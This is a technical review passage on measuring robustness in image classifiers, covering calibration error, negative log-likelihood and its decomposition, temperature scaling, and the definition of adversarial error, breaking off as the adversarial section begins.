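# Calibration, negative log-likelihood and adversarial error as joint measures of robustness in image classifiers

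## Why one classifier receives several robustness scores

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers are now deep neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. Developers usually judge them by accuracy, the share of correct labels on test images not used in training. Those test images tend to come from the same source as the training images, but the images a classifier receives after deployment often come from other cameras, places or drawing styles. Robustness means that performance holds up when the images change in this way.

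Researchers cannot test a classifier on images that do not exist yet, so they measure quantities that they hope will track its performance on later data. Calibration error, negative log-likelihood and adversarial error are three that recur in the literature. All three start from the same network's outputs, but they often rank a group of networks differently.

### From an image to a confidence

For each image the network produces one raw number per class, the logit. Logits have no fixed scale and can be negative. The softmax function converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities:

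$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the terms add up to one. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

A classifier's confidence depends only on its outputs, while the probability it assigns to the true class also depends on the label. For example, given a photograph of what looks like a husky, a classifier might assign logits of 2, 1 and 0 to the classes dog, wolf and fox. The exponentials of these logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The decision is therefore "dog", with a confidence of 0.67. If the animal is a dog, the decision is right and the true class received 0.67. If it is a wolf, the confidence is still 0.67, but the decision is wrong and the true class received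 only 0.24.

Classification error is the share of images with a wrong decision, or one minus accuracy. It does not measure the classifier's confidence. Doubling the three logits to 4, 2 and 0 raises the confidence to 0.87, but the decision is still "dog". A classifier that doubled its logits on every image would make the same mistakes with more confidence, so its classification error would not change.

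### Three questions about the same output

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of images with similar confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) illustrates calibration with 100 predictions that each have a confidence of 0.8, of which about 80 should be correct. A useless classifier can easily have no calibration error. With three equally common classes, a program that ignores the image and gives each class a probability of one third is right a third of the time, so its confidence matches its accuracy.

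Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. In the husky example, the NLL is 0.41 if the animal is a dog and 1.41 if it is a wolf.

Adversarial error is the share of images that the classifier already gets wrong or that an attacker can make it get wrong by changing the pixels within a stated limit, called the attack budget. For the husky, the attacker has to raise the logit for "wolf" above the logit for "dog", which starts out 1 higher. The size of the pixel change needed depends on how steeply the logits respond to the pixels, which cannot be inferred from the logits themselves or from the confidence of 0.67.

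Doubling the logits changes ECE and NLL but leaves adversarial error the same. The boundaries between the classes don't move, so an attacker can still cause the classifier to mislabel the same set of images.

Real networks can also rank differently depending on the score. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) compares versions of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, that differ only in the training objective. All were trained on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly softened targets, cut ECE substantially, but another objective, cosine softmax, reached a lower NLL. A third, the logit penalty, did well on accuracy but had the worst calibration in the comparison.

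### Familiar data and shifted data

In-distribution (ID) data are test images from the same source as the training images. For a network trained on the ImageNet training set, the ImageNet validation set is ID. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data show the same classes but come from a different source. For example, ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings instead of photographs. The change from ID to OOD data is called a distribution shift.

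Some authors also use "OOD" for images of classes that the network never learned. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado et al., 2019) covers both senses, and for the second it tests networks trained to recognise ten kinds of object on pictures of house numbers. None of the ten classes is correct for such a picture, so classification error, ECE and NLL are undefined. Comparing the three scores therefore requires OOD data in the first sense, with the classes held fixed.

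Shifts also differ in origin. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) calls a shift natural only if the images are unmodified. Its natural datasets include ImageNetV2, which another group made by repeating the collection of the ImageNet test set, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes and shares 113 classes with ImageNet. A synthetic shift comes from an algorithm that modifies existing images. The best-known example is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). It applies 15 types of corruption, including noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, to the ImageNet validation images at five levels of severity each.

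Studies differ in how they separate synthetic from natural shifts. Taori and colleagues class a stylised version of ImageNet, in which an algorithm repaints the photographs, as a synthetic shift. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) count a similar dataset towards OOD robustness, together with sketches. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) include differences between simulated car interiors among their natural shifts. When two studies disagree about "OOD performance", they may have used different images, so that is worth checking first.

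Held-out OOD data come from a further shifted dataset, separate from both the training source and the shift one wants to predict. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on the photographs in PACS, a benchmark with four image styles, and wants to predict how it will do on the sketches. The art paintings and cartoons can serve as the held-out data, and Wenzel and colleagues average the performance on such remaining datasets. This requires labelled images from at least one extra source, which many developers do not have. Scores that need only ID data appeal in large part because they avoid this requirement.

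### How the research programmes grew apart

Interest in calibration began with decisions that depend on knowing when the classifier is likely to be wrong. Guo and colleagues gave the examples of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors when the camera network has low confidence about an obstacle, and an automated diagnosis system, which should refer low-confidence cases to a doctor. Ovadia and colleagues extended the argument to shifted data in 2019. They reasoned that accuracy will fall as images become less like the training set, but if confidence falls too, a user can still judge the risk and the system can abstain.

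Researchers also had a theoretical reason to measure calibration. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) sets out the argument, which Wald and colleagues used in 2021, that a classifier calibrated across all environments (the different sources data may come from) will also generalise to unseen ones. Checking calibration on one ID test set is not enough to meet this condition, because it covers only one environment.

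Most classifiers are trained to minimise NLL, under the name cross-entropy. Researchers on uncertainty adopted it as a general measure of how good the probabilities are, and some also read it as an indirect measure of calibration. Ovadia and colleagues noted its merits but also that it can give too much weight to very small probabilities, so that a few confident mistakes dominate the average.

Adversarial error came out of the discovery that tiny, carefully chosen changes to the pixels can make a good classifier fail. It has an obvious use in security. It also appeals as a general measure because a classifier that withstands the most damaging change of a given size withstands every other change of that size. But this covers only small changes, and a sketch of a dog differs greatly from a photograph of one. Research on adversarial robustness still grew to more than 5,000 papers by 2022, according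 to a count cited by Wenzel and colleagues. Hendrycks and Dietterich remarked in 2019 that "adversarial robustness" had often become interchangeable with "robustness". Partly in response, they built ImageNet-C to measure average performance under ordinary corruptions that are not tailored to the network.

Each programme had its own test and produced its own remedy. The standard remedy for adversarial error was to train on attacked images. Ovadia and colleagues found that averaging several independently trained networks worked best under strong corruption. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and found little or no transfer from synthetic to natural robustness. Training on more varied data was the only measure that helped on several natural shifts, and it did not always work.

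Part of the confusion came from accuracy itself, because robustness can be judged by a model's accuracy on shifted images or by how far its accuracy drops. In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model falls from 80% accuracy on the standard test to 75% on the shifted one, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted images, but it drops 14 points and the first drops only 5. Hendrycks and Dietterich had met the same difficulty on ImageNet-C. From AlexNet (2012) to ResNet-50, classification error on clean images fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, and their index of error on corrupted images fell from 100 to 76.7. When they measured only the extra error that the corruptions caused, the improvement disappeared.

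Findings about how calibration relates to accuracy reversed within a few years. In 2017 Guo and colleagues reported that deeper and wider networks had lower classification error but higher ECE, which suggested that the changes that improved accuracy also made confidence scores less reliable. In 2021 Minderer and colleagues found that, among more recent models, the more accurate ones tended to be better calibrated.

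### Comparing rankings

Much of the evidence on how the scores relate takes the form of a rank correlation. One ranks a set of models by one score, ranks them again by another, and asks how far the two orders agree. Spearman's coefficient, the usual choice, is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly reversed ones and near 0 when the orders have nothing to do with each other. Without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

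where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of model $i$. The distances between the scores themselves drop out, so the relation need not be a straight line.

Hesse and colleagues published scores for several popular ImageNet models. The table below shows five of these models, with their ranks in brackets. The two robustness columns give accuracy under shift and accuracy under attack, each as a fraction of accuracy on clean images. The calibration column combines ECE with a close variant, and the model with the lowest error ranks first.

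| Model | Accuracy | OOD robustness | Adversarial robustness | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.86 (1) | 0.81 (1) | 0.26 (1) | 0.0040 (4) |
| DINOv2-B | 0.85 (2) | 0.79 (2) | 0.12 (4) | 0.0011 (1) |
| ViT-B/16-MAE | 0.84 (3) | 0.58 (3) | 0.25 (2) | 0.0049 (5) |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.81 (4) | 0.56 (4) | 0.18 (3) | 0.0034 (3) |
| ResNet50 | 0.76 (5) | 0.50 (5) | 0.03 (5) | 0.0021 (2) |

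The five models rank in the same order on accuracy and OOD robustness, so $\rho = 1$. The rank differences between accuracy and adversarial robustness are 0, 2, 1, 1 and 0. Their squares sum to 6, so $\rho = 1 - 36/120 = 0.7$. The squared differences between accuracy and calibration sum to 24, so $\rho = -0.2$. ResNet50, for example, is the least accurate of the five but the second best calibrated.

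Five models are far too few to support a firm conclusion. Of the 120 possible orders, 14 would give a coefficient of 0.7 or more, so chance alone produces such a value about one time in nine. The choice of models matters even more. The same published list includes CLIP-L/14, which was trained on image-caption pairs and classifies an image by matching it to class names. It ties with ResNet50 for the lowest accuracy but has the highest OOD robustness, 1.04. Adding it to the table lowers the correlation between accuracy and OOD robustness from 1 to about 0.3.

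This sensitivity probably explains many of the contradictions in the older literature. Hesse and colleagues scored 326 models and found that several of their correlations contradicted earlier papers. When they repeated the earlier analyses on pools of models about as small as the original ones, they reproduced most of the earlier results.

The sign of a correlation coefficient also depends on each paper's convention. Wenzel and colleagues orient every score so that a positive coefficient means classifiers that do better on one score tend to do better on the other. Hesse and colleagues use the calibration error itself, which is lower for better-calibrated classifiers, so a negative correlation with accuracy means that more accurate classifiers tend to be better calibrated.

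Rank correlation can also show whether a score ranks models in a similar order when conditions change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite imagery models that shares its main title with the work of Hesse and colleagues, compares model rankings after training on 75% and on 1% of the available data. It uses Kendall's coefficient, which is based on the share of model pairs that keep their order. The coefficient was 0.75 for accuracy but only 0.28 for calibration. Leaving ties aside, roughly 88% of pairs kept their order on accuracy and 64% on calibration, compared with 50% expected by chance. Being the best-calibrated model in one setting therefore gave little assurance of being the best calibrated in the other.

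How are calibration error, NLL and adversarial error related, by definition and in practice? What do researchers learn by measuring all three on the same networks under the same conditions?

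## Calibration error, log-likelihood and the link between them

Expected calibration error (ECE) and negative log-likelihood (NLL) overlap because both depend on miscalibration. The expected NLL is the sum of a calibration term, which measures miscalibration differently from ECE, and a refinement term, which depends on how well the classifier's outputs separate the classes. A change in confidence can therefore lower the NLL considerably without correcting any mistakes.

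### Measuring top-label calibration

A classifier is top-label calibrated if its accuracy equals its confidence at every level of confidence. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true class and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. The condition is then

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

Nobody can check this directly on a finite test set. Confidence varies continuously, so few images share exactly the same value, and the accuracy on a single image can only be 0 or 1. ECE gets round the problem by grouping. One divides the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ intervals, or bins, usually of equal width, and sorts the $n$ test images into them by confidence. In each bin $B_m$ one computes the accuracy and the mean confidence, takes the absolute difference, and weights it by the bin's share of the images:

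$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The table below works this out for 100 invented images and five bins. The lowest bin, from 0 to 0.2, is empty.

| Confidence bin | Images | Correct | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | Share of images × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.4 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
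| 0.6–0.8 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 50 | 43 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.040 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.085. This classifier is underconfident when its confidence is below 0.6, where it is right more often than its confidence implies, and overconfident above 0.6. ECE uses the absolute value of each gap and so doesn't show its direction, which is why researchers often also plot accuracy against confidence in a reliability diagram. Some report the maximum calibration error too, which is the largest gap in any bin. Here it is 0.15, from a bin of only ten images.

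Guo and colleagues used 15 bins. Most of the networks in their 2017 study had an ECE between 4% and 10%.

### Why ECE is hard to estimate

ECE depends on the number of bins. If all 100 images in the table go into one bin, the accuracy is 0.71, the mean confidence is 0.745, and the ECE falls from 0.085 to 0.035 because the underconfident and overconfident images partly offset each other. Splitting a bin either raises ECE or leaves it unchanged.

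The same cancellation can happen inside a narrower bin. Suppose the bin from 0.8 to 1.0 holds 50 images with a confidence of 0.82, of which 49 are correct, and 50 images with a confidence of 0.98, of which 41 are correct. Confidence differs from accuracy by 0.16 in each group, but the bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so the bin contributes nothing to ECE.

Finer bins reduce this cancellation, but they contain fewer images, which biases ECE upwards. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier gives every image in a bin a confidence of 0.9. With ten images in the bin, the most likely number of correct answers is nine, but this happens only 39% of the time, and any other number produces a gap. Because ECE uses absolute values, gaps above and below do not average out over repeated samples. The expected gap is about 0.07 with ten images and still about 0.008 with 1,000. If every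 image had its own bin, the same classifier would have an expected ECE of 0.18.

Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020) point out in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that this bias may differ between models, so a difference in ECE between two models may come partly from the estimator. Error of this kind also affects any correlation between ECE and another score.

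ECE also depends only on the predicted class. In the husky example, the classifier gave 0.67 to "dog" and divided the remaining 0.33 between "wolf" and "fox". Any other division would give the same ECE. Class-wise calibration is stricter, because it requires the probability for each class, taken separately, to match how often that class is correct. Canonical calibration requires the whole vector of probabilities to match the class frequencies among images that receive that vector. Among images that all receive 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, 67% should be dogs, 24% wolves and 9% foxes.

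Canonical calibration is the strongest of these conditions and the hardest to measure. Each bin would have to group images with similar probability vectors, but with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, two vectors are seldom close in every component. *h-calibration* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the bias of one family of estimators grows with the number of classes, and that the number of images needed to offset it grows exponentially.

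Researchers have proposed several replacements for equal-width bins. Adaptive binning moves the boundaries so that each bin holds the same number of images. The thresholded adaptive calibration error (TACE) does this for every class and drops probabilities below a chosen threshold. Ashukha and colleagues used TACE to compare several ways of averaging the predictions of multiple networks on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images in 100 classes. The ranking of these methods changed with the threshold and the number of bins.

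Later estimators have better guarantees for large test sets. Kernel estimators replace hard bins with weighted averages that give the most weight to images with similar probabilities. Another approach increases the number of bins as the test set grows. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) cites an error bound for the two-class case under which the number of bins should grow with the cube root of the number of images, so doubling the bins takes eight times as many images.

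Calibration error can also be measured without bins. One way is to sort the images by confidence, keep a running total of the differences between confidence and correctness, and measure how far the total moves from zero. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) describes two such measures, the KS error and the empirical cumulative calibration error. Its own benchmark still uses ordinary ECE, which remains in common use despite its faults.

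### NLL as a proper score

For $n$ images with true classes $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the NLL is

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_{y_i}(x_i)$$

where $p_{y_i}(x_i)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the true class of image $x_i$. No bins are involved. The average over a test set is an unbiased estimate of the expected NLL on new images from the same source, which is not true of ECE.

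NLL is also a strictly proper score, meaning that its expected value is lowest exactly when the reported probabilities equal the true ones. Suppose that images of a certain kind show a dog 90% of the time and a cat otherwise, and that a classifier reports a probability $q$ for "dog". Its expected NLL is $-0.9\ln q - 0.1\ln(1-q)$, which is lowest only at $q = 0.9$.

Other plausible scores do not have this property. One example is one minus the probability given to the true class. For images that are dogs 90% of the time, a classifier that gives "dog" probability $q$ has an expected score of $0.9(1-q) + 0.1q = 0.9 - 0.8q$, which is lowest at $q = 1$. A classifier trained to minimize this score would therefore do best by giving "dog" a probability of 1 for these images, instead of 0.9.

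Proper scores were first put to practical use in weather forecasting. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, recounts that statisticians thought of them as reward systems for human experts, designed so that forecasters would gain nothing by reporting probabilities they did not believe. The meteorologist Glenn Brier published another proper score, the Brier score, in 1950. It uses the squared distance between the reported probabilities and the outcome.

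ECE is not a proper score. The true probabilities give the minimum ECE of zero, but other forecasts can too, even ones that don't depend on the image. For example, if two classes are equally common, a program that always gives each a probability of 0.5 has an ECE of zero given enough images. A classifier that is always certain and right also has an ECE of zero. NLL distinguishes the two, since it is 0.693 for the program and 0 for the classifier.

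### Splitting the NLL into calibration and refinement

Bröcker derived a decomposition that holds for every strictly proper score with a finite number of outcomes. For NLL, the derivation takes only a little algebra. Let $p$ be the vector of probabilities that the classifier gives to an image, and let $c$ be the vector of true class frequencies among all images that receive the same $p$. If the classifier is canonically calibrated, $c$ always equals $p$.

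Among the images that receive $p$, class $k$ is the true one with frequency $c_k$, and whenever it is, the loss is $-\ln p_k$. The expected loss for this group is therefore $-\sum_k c_k \ln p_k$. Adding and subtracting $\sum_k c_k \ln c_k$ gives

$$-\sum_k c_k \ln p_k = \sum_k c_k \ln\frac{c_k}{p_k} \;-\; \sum_k c_k \ln c_k$$

The first sum on the right is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from $p$ to $c$, which is never negative and is zero only when $p = c$. The remaining term is the Shannon entropy of $c$, written $H(c)$, which measures how uncertain the true class still is once the classifier's output is known. Averaging over all the outputs that the classifier produces gives the full decomposition:

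$$\mathbb{E}[\text{NLL}] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{KL}(c \,\|\, p)\bigr]}_{\text{calibration term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[H(c)\bigr]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

Lower is better for both terms. Refinement is zero if the output always determines the true class, and highest if the output carries no information about the class. It includes both ambiguity that no classifier could remove, such as a photograph too blurred to identify, and distinctions that this classifier fails to make.

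For example, a classifier labels 100 images, 50 of cats and 50 of dogs. It labels 50 images "cat" and 50 "dog", each with a confidence of 0.99, and 45 labels in each group are correct. The 90 correct images each contribute $-\ln 0.99 = 0.010$ and the 10 errors each contribute $-\ln 0.01 = 4.605$, so the NLL is 0.470. The ECE is $0.99 - 0.90 = 0.09$.

Now let the same classifier make the same decisions with a confidence of 0.90. The NLL falls to $-0.9\ln 0.90 - 0.1\ln 0.10 = 0.325$ and the ECE to 0, but the classification error is still 10%. The drop in NLL is 0.144, calculated before rounding. The KL divergence for the original confidence gives the same number:

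$$0.9\ln\frac{0.90}{0.99} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.10}{0.01} = 0.144$$

The next table adds the program that always reports 0.5, for comparison.

| | Confidence 0.99 | Confidence 0.90 | Always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification error | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| ECE | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| NLL | 0.470 | 0.325 | 0.693 |
| Calibration term | 0.144 | 0 | 0 |
| Refinement | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.693 |

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) gives the two terms another meaning, based on recalibration. Recalibration may replace each output $p$ with any other vector, as long as identical outputs receive identical replacements. The best replacement is $c$. Refinement is the NLL that remains after this ideal recalibration, and the calibration term is the amount that recalibration removes. This suggests estimating both without bins, by fitting a recalibration on labelled data and measuring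 how far the NLL falls.

### How ECE relates to the calibration term

If the calibration term is zero, the true calibration error that ECE estimates is also zero. More generally, Pinsker's inequality implies that the true error cannot exceed the square root of half the calibration term. This bound is loose in the cat and dog example, where it is 0.27 and the actual gap is 0.09.

The calibration term can be positive even when the top-label calibration error is zero. Suppose a classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but their true frequencies are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. ECE is zero because the top-label confidence matches the true frequency. The calibration term is 0.22 because the probabilities of the other two classes are swapped, and this is larger than in the overconfident example.

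The size of the gap does not determine the calibration term either. With two classes and a gap of 0.09, a confidence of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.90 give a term of 0.144, while a confidence of 0.69 and an accuracy of 0.60 give only 0.018. The same overconfidence raises NLL far more when confidence is near 1. ECE and the calibration term can therefore rank two miscalibrated classifiers in opposite orders, even with unlimited data.

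Gruber (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores*, uses "proper calibration error" for a calibration term that comes from decomposing a proper score. Plaud and colleagues note that ECE's absolute gap is not such a term. Measuring how much miscalibration adds to the NLL requires estimating the KL term itself.

### Temperature scaling

The usual way to correct a network's confidence after training is temperature scaling. It divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

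$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a temperature below 1 pushes them apart. For two classes, the logits differ by 4.60 at a confidence of 0.99 and by 2.20 at a confidence of 0.90. A temperature of 2.09 therefore turns the overconfident cat and dog classifier into the calibrated one.

One chooses $T$ by minimising NLL on a held-out set of labelled images, called the calibration set. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the NLL is a convex function of $1/T$, so simple search methods will find the minimum. At that minimum, the observed NLL equals the NLL expected if the scaled probabilities were true. The method fails if the classifier makes no mistakes on the calibration set, because the NLL then keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero and the fit pushes every confidence to 1. The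 calibration set is then most likely too small, and Mattei and Loureiro suggest ruling out temperatures below 1 as a safeguard.

Like doubling the logits in the husky example, temperature scaling does not change any decision or the classification error. It does not change refinement either, because two images have the same output after scaling exactly when they had the same output before. The groups of images behind each $c$ are therefore unchanged, and so is the average of $H(c)$. Any reduction in expected NLL has to come from the calibration term.

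Temperature scaling doesn't always remove the whole calibration term, because its one adjustable number cannot correct a classifier that is underconfident on some images and overconfident on others. In the earlier example of cancellation, the classifier was right on 98% of the images with a confidence of 0.82 and on 82% of those with a confidence of 0.98. With two classes, any temperature leaves the less accurate group with the higher confidence.

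Guo and colleagues nevertheless found that fitting one number, the temperature, was usually enough. It cut the ECE of a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%, and that of a 152-layer residual network on ImageNet from 5.48% to 1.86%. They also tried matrix scaling, which multiplies the logits by a full matrix and adds a constant for each class. This raised the ECE of the CIFAR-100 network to 25.49%, and on ImageNet the fit did not converge. With 1,000 classes, matrix scaling has about a million parameters, and they had 25,000 validation images to fit them.

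These results bear on a disagreement about how to recalibrate. Huang and colleagues argue that proper scores such as NLL make poor objectives because minimising them on finite data can overfit the sample and leave the calibration error uncontrolled. Matrix scaling has this problem. But temperature scaling minimises the same NLL on the same images and works well, which suggests that the number of parameters matters more here than the objective. Mattei and Loureiro report that later researchers made matrix scaling competitive by penalising extreme parameter values.

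Mattei and Loureiro also prove that temperature scaling is the only method in this linear family that never changes a decision. For an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of several networks, this guarantee depends on when the scaling is done. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) points out that scaling each network before averaging can change the decision. Suppose three networks choosing between classes A and B give A probabilities of 0.999, 0.20 and 0.20. The average is 0.47, so the ensemble chooses B. With a temperature of 2, the probabilities become 0.97, 0.33 and 0.33, the average rises to 0.55, and the ensemble chooses A.

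Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of temperature scaling for calibration, but Mattei and Loureiro trace the method to the statistician David Cox. In 1958 he fitted the same parameter to two-class forecasts and tested whether it differed from 1. Medical researchers still use versions of his test.

### When NLL rises while error falls

Guo and colleagues noticed in 2017 that NLL and classification error can move in opposite directions during training. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 and cut the learning rate tenfold after 250 epochs. NLL and classification error on the test set both fell immediately. The NLL then began to rise, while the classification error kept falling from 29% to 27%.

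In their explanation, once a network classifies nearly all the training images correctly, it can lower its training NLL further only by becoming more confident. That confidence carries over to test images, where the network still makes mistakes.

The decomposition shows how both changes can occur together. Suppose further training lowers the cat and dog classifier's error from 10% to 8% and raises its confidence from 0.90 to 0.99. The refinement term falls from 0.325 to 0.279, but the calibration term grows from 0 to 0.099. The NLL therefore rises from 0.325 to 0.378, even though the classifier makes fewer mistakes and separates the classes better.

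Guo and colleagues linked miscalibration to other changes in how people built networks. In their experiments, networks tended to be less well calibrated if they used batch normalisation, a technique that stabilises training, or less weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values. Increasing weight decay kept improving calibration well past the point at which accuracy was best. They said they could not claim that these factors caused the miscalibration.

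The 2021 comparison by Minderer and colleagues showed that later networks did not continue the trend. Ray and Srivastava name Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixer as the newer designs that did well on both accuracy and calibration. Accuracy and calibration did conflict in the 2017 networks that Guo and colleagues studied, but high accuracy does not necessarily bring poor calibration. Mattei and Loureiro cite theoretical work on logistic regression, a much simpler model, in which calibration does not steadily worsen as the number of parameters grows relative to the data.

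Berta and colleagues based a training method on the decomposition. Developers commonly use early stopping, which keeps the version of a network with the lowest validation NLL. When Berta and colleagues tracked an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, a ten-class benchmark, the calibration and refinement terms reached their minima at different times, and the version with the lowest NLL minimised neither. Since temperature scaling can reduce the calibration term after training, they proposed choosing the version with the best refinement and calibrating it afterwards.

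To estimate refinement, they fit a temperature after every epoch and record the validation NLL that remains. They tested this with two network designs on three image datasets, training each combination ten times. Applying temperature scaling to the conventionally chosen checkpoint clearly lowered the test NLL. Choosing the checkpoint by its NLL after scaling lowered it further, and did so more consistently than choosing by validation accuracy. The method also helped on most of the larger tabular datasets, but results on small or easy datasets were noisy. The estimate depends on how well the recalibration works, because any miscalibration that a single temperature cannot remove is counted as refinement.

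The distinction also matters when comparing training objectives. Berta and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Wang and colleagues that a different training loss can improve calibration before temperature scaling but not after it. If a network has a low ECE straight after training, as the one trained with label smoothing did in the ResNet-50 comparison, the competing networks may therefore be able to match it once a single temperature is fitted to each.

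### How far to trust a raw NLL

The negative logarithm has no upper limit, so a few images can dominate the average. In the cat and dog example with a confidence of 0.99, the ten errors account for 98% of the NLL. If a classifier gives the true class a probability of one in a million on 100 of 10,000 test images, those images add 0.138 to the NLL, about as much as the entire calibration term in the example. If it gives the true class a probability of zero on any image, the NLL is infinite. Mislabelled test images can also add a lot to the NLL, because a confident correct prediction is then scored as a confident error.

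The Brier score is less sensitive to such cases because the loss on any one image has an upper limit. Lowering the confidence from 0.99 to 0.90 in the example reduces the Brier score by 8%, from 0.196 to 0.180, and NLL by 31%. In practice the two scores often agree. Ashukha and colleagues found them highly correlated across many models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

Large individual losses also make the average less certain. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, recommend an approximate 95% interval of two standard errors on either side of the average. At a confidence of 0.99, the NLL is 0.47 ± 0.28 with 100 images and 0.47 ± 0.03 with 10,000.

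A more serious objection is that a model can have a high NLL simply because its temperature is wrong. Bröcker warned more generally that poor calibration in one forecast can outweigh poor resolution (the ability to tell cases apart) in another. For example, a second cat and dog classifier with an error of 15% and a confidence of 0.85 is perfectly calibrated and has an NLL of 0.423. This is lower than the raw NLL of 0.470 for the classifier with a 10% error and a confidence of 0.99. After temperature scaling, the more accurate classifier has the lower NLL, at 0.325 compared with 0.423.

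Ashukha and colleagues found such a reversal on ImageNet when they compared ensembles of ResNet-50 networks with and without test-time augmentation, which averages the predictions for several altered copies of each test image. Augmentation worsened the ensembles' raw NLL but improved their NLL when each method was set to its best temperature. On other datasets, temperature scaling removed much of the apparent advantage of several Bayesian methods over ordinary networks. They concluded that researchers should compare NLL only at the optimal temperature, a measure they called the calibrated log-likelihood.

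Deshpande and colleagues raise a different concern, which recalibration does not address. A lower NLL means that the predicted distribution is closer to the true one in KL divergence, but people often take it as evidence of other strengths. In their regression examples, the model with the better log-likelihood sometimes had a larger average prediction error. In another example, an approximation with a better log-likelihood gave such a wide range for an effect that an analyst would have missed it, although the exact calculation showed it clearly. None of these examples involved image classifiers, but the same reasoning applies to them. Guo and colleagues saw the same kind of disagreement between objectives when NLL rose while classification error fell.

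These objections do not make NLL a worse choice than ECE. A classifier cannot improve its expected NLL by reporting miscalibrated probabilities, and an uninformative classifier cannot reach a low NLL by matching its confidence to its accuracy. NLL also measures calibration and class separation together, so its main weakness as a single number is that it does not show which of them causes a difference in NLL. Reporting NLL before and after temperature scaling largely solves this, because the drop approximates the calibration term and the remainder approximates refinement.

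Once the calibration term is removed, however, NLL may add little information beyond accuracy. Ashukha and colleagues found a correlation between log-likelihood and accuracy of above 0.86 before temperature scaling and above 0.95 after it. Much of the difference between raw NLL and accuracy in those models came from an error in confidence that temperature scaling could correct with a single parameter.

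The corrected score also requires labelled images to fit the temperature. Ashukha and colleagues split the test set in half at random, fit the temperature on each half, measure the NLL on the other, and average the results over five splits. This works when both halves come from the same source as the images of interest. A developer who expects shifted data usually has no labelled sample of it, and a temperature fitted on ID images may be wrong for the shifted data.

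## Adversarial error and its link to likelihood

Calibration error and NLL depend only on the classifier's outputs for the test images. Adversarial error also depends on the classifier's outputs for every slightly altered version of those images, and nobody can check all of these versions. Researchers therefore search for alterations that cause mistakes and count the images for which the search succeeds.

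### Norms and budgets

Let $x_i$ be a test image with true class $y_i$, let $\delta$ be the change an attacker makes to its pixels, and let $\hat{y}(x)$ be the class that the classifier predicts for $x$. The adversarial error at budget $\varepsilon$ is

$$\text{AE}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\,\hat{y}(x_i+\delta) \neq y_i \ \text{ for some } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\,\bigr]$$

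where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Ordinary mistakes count too, because $\delta$ may be zero. Many papers report robust accuracy instead, which is one minus this error.

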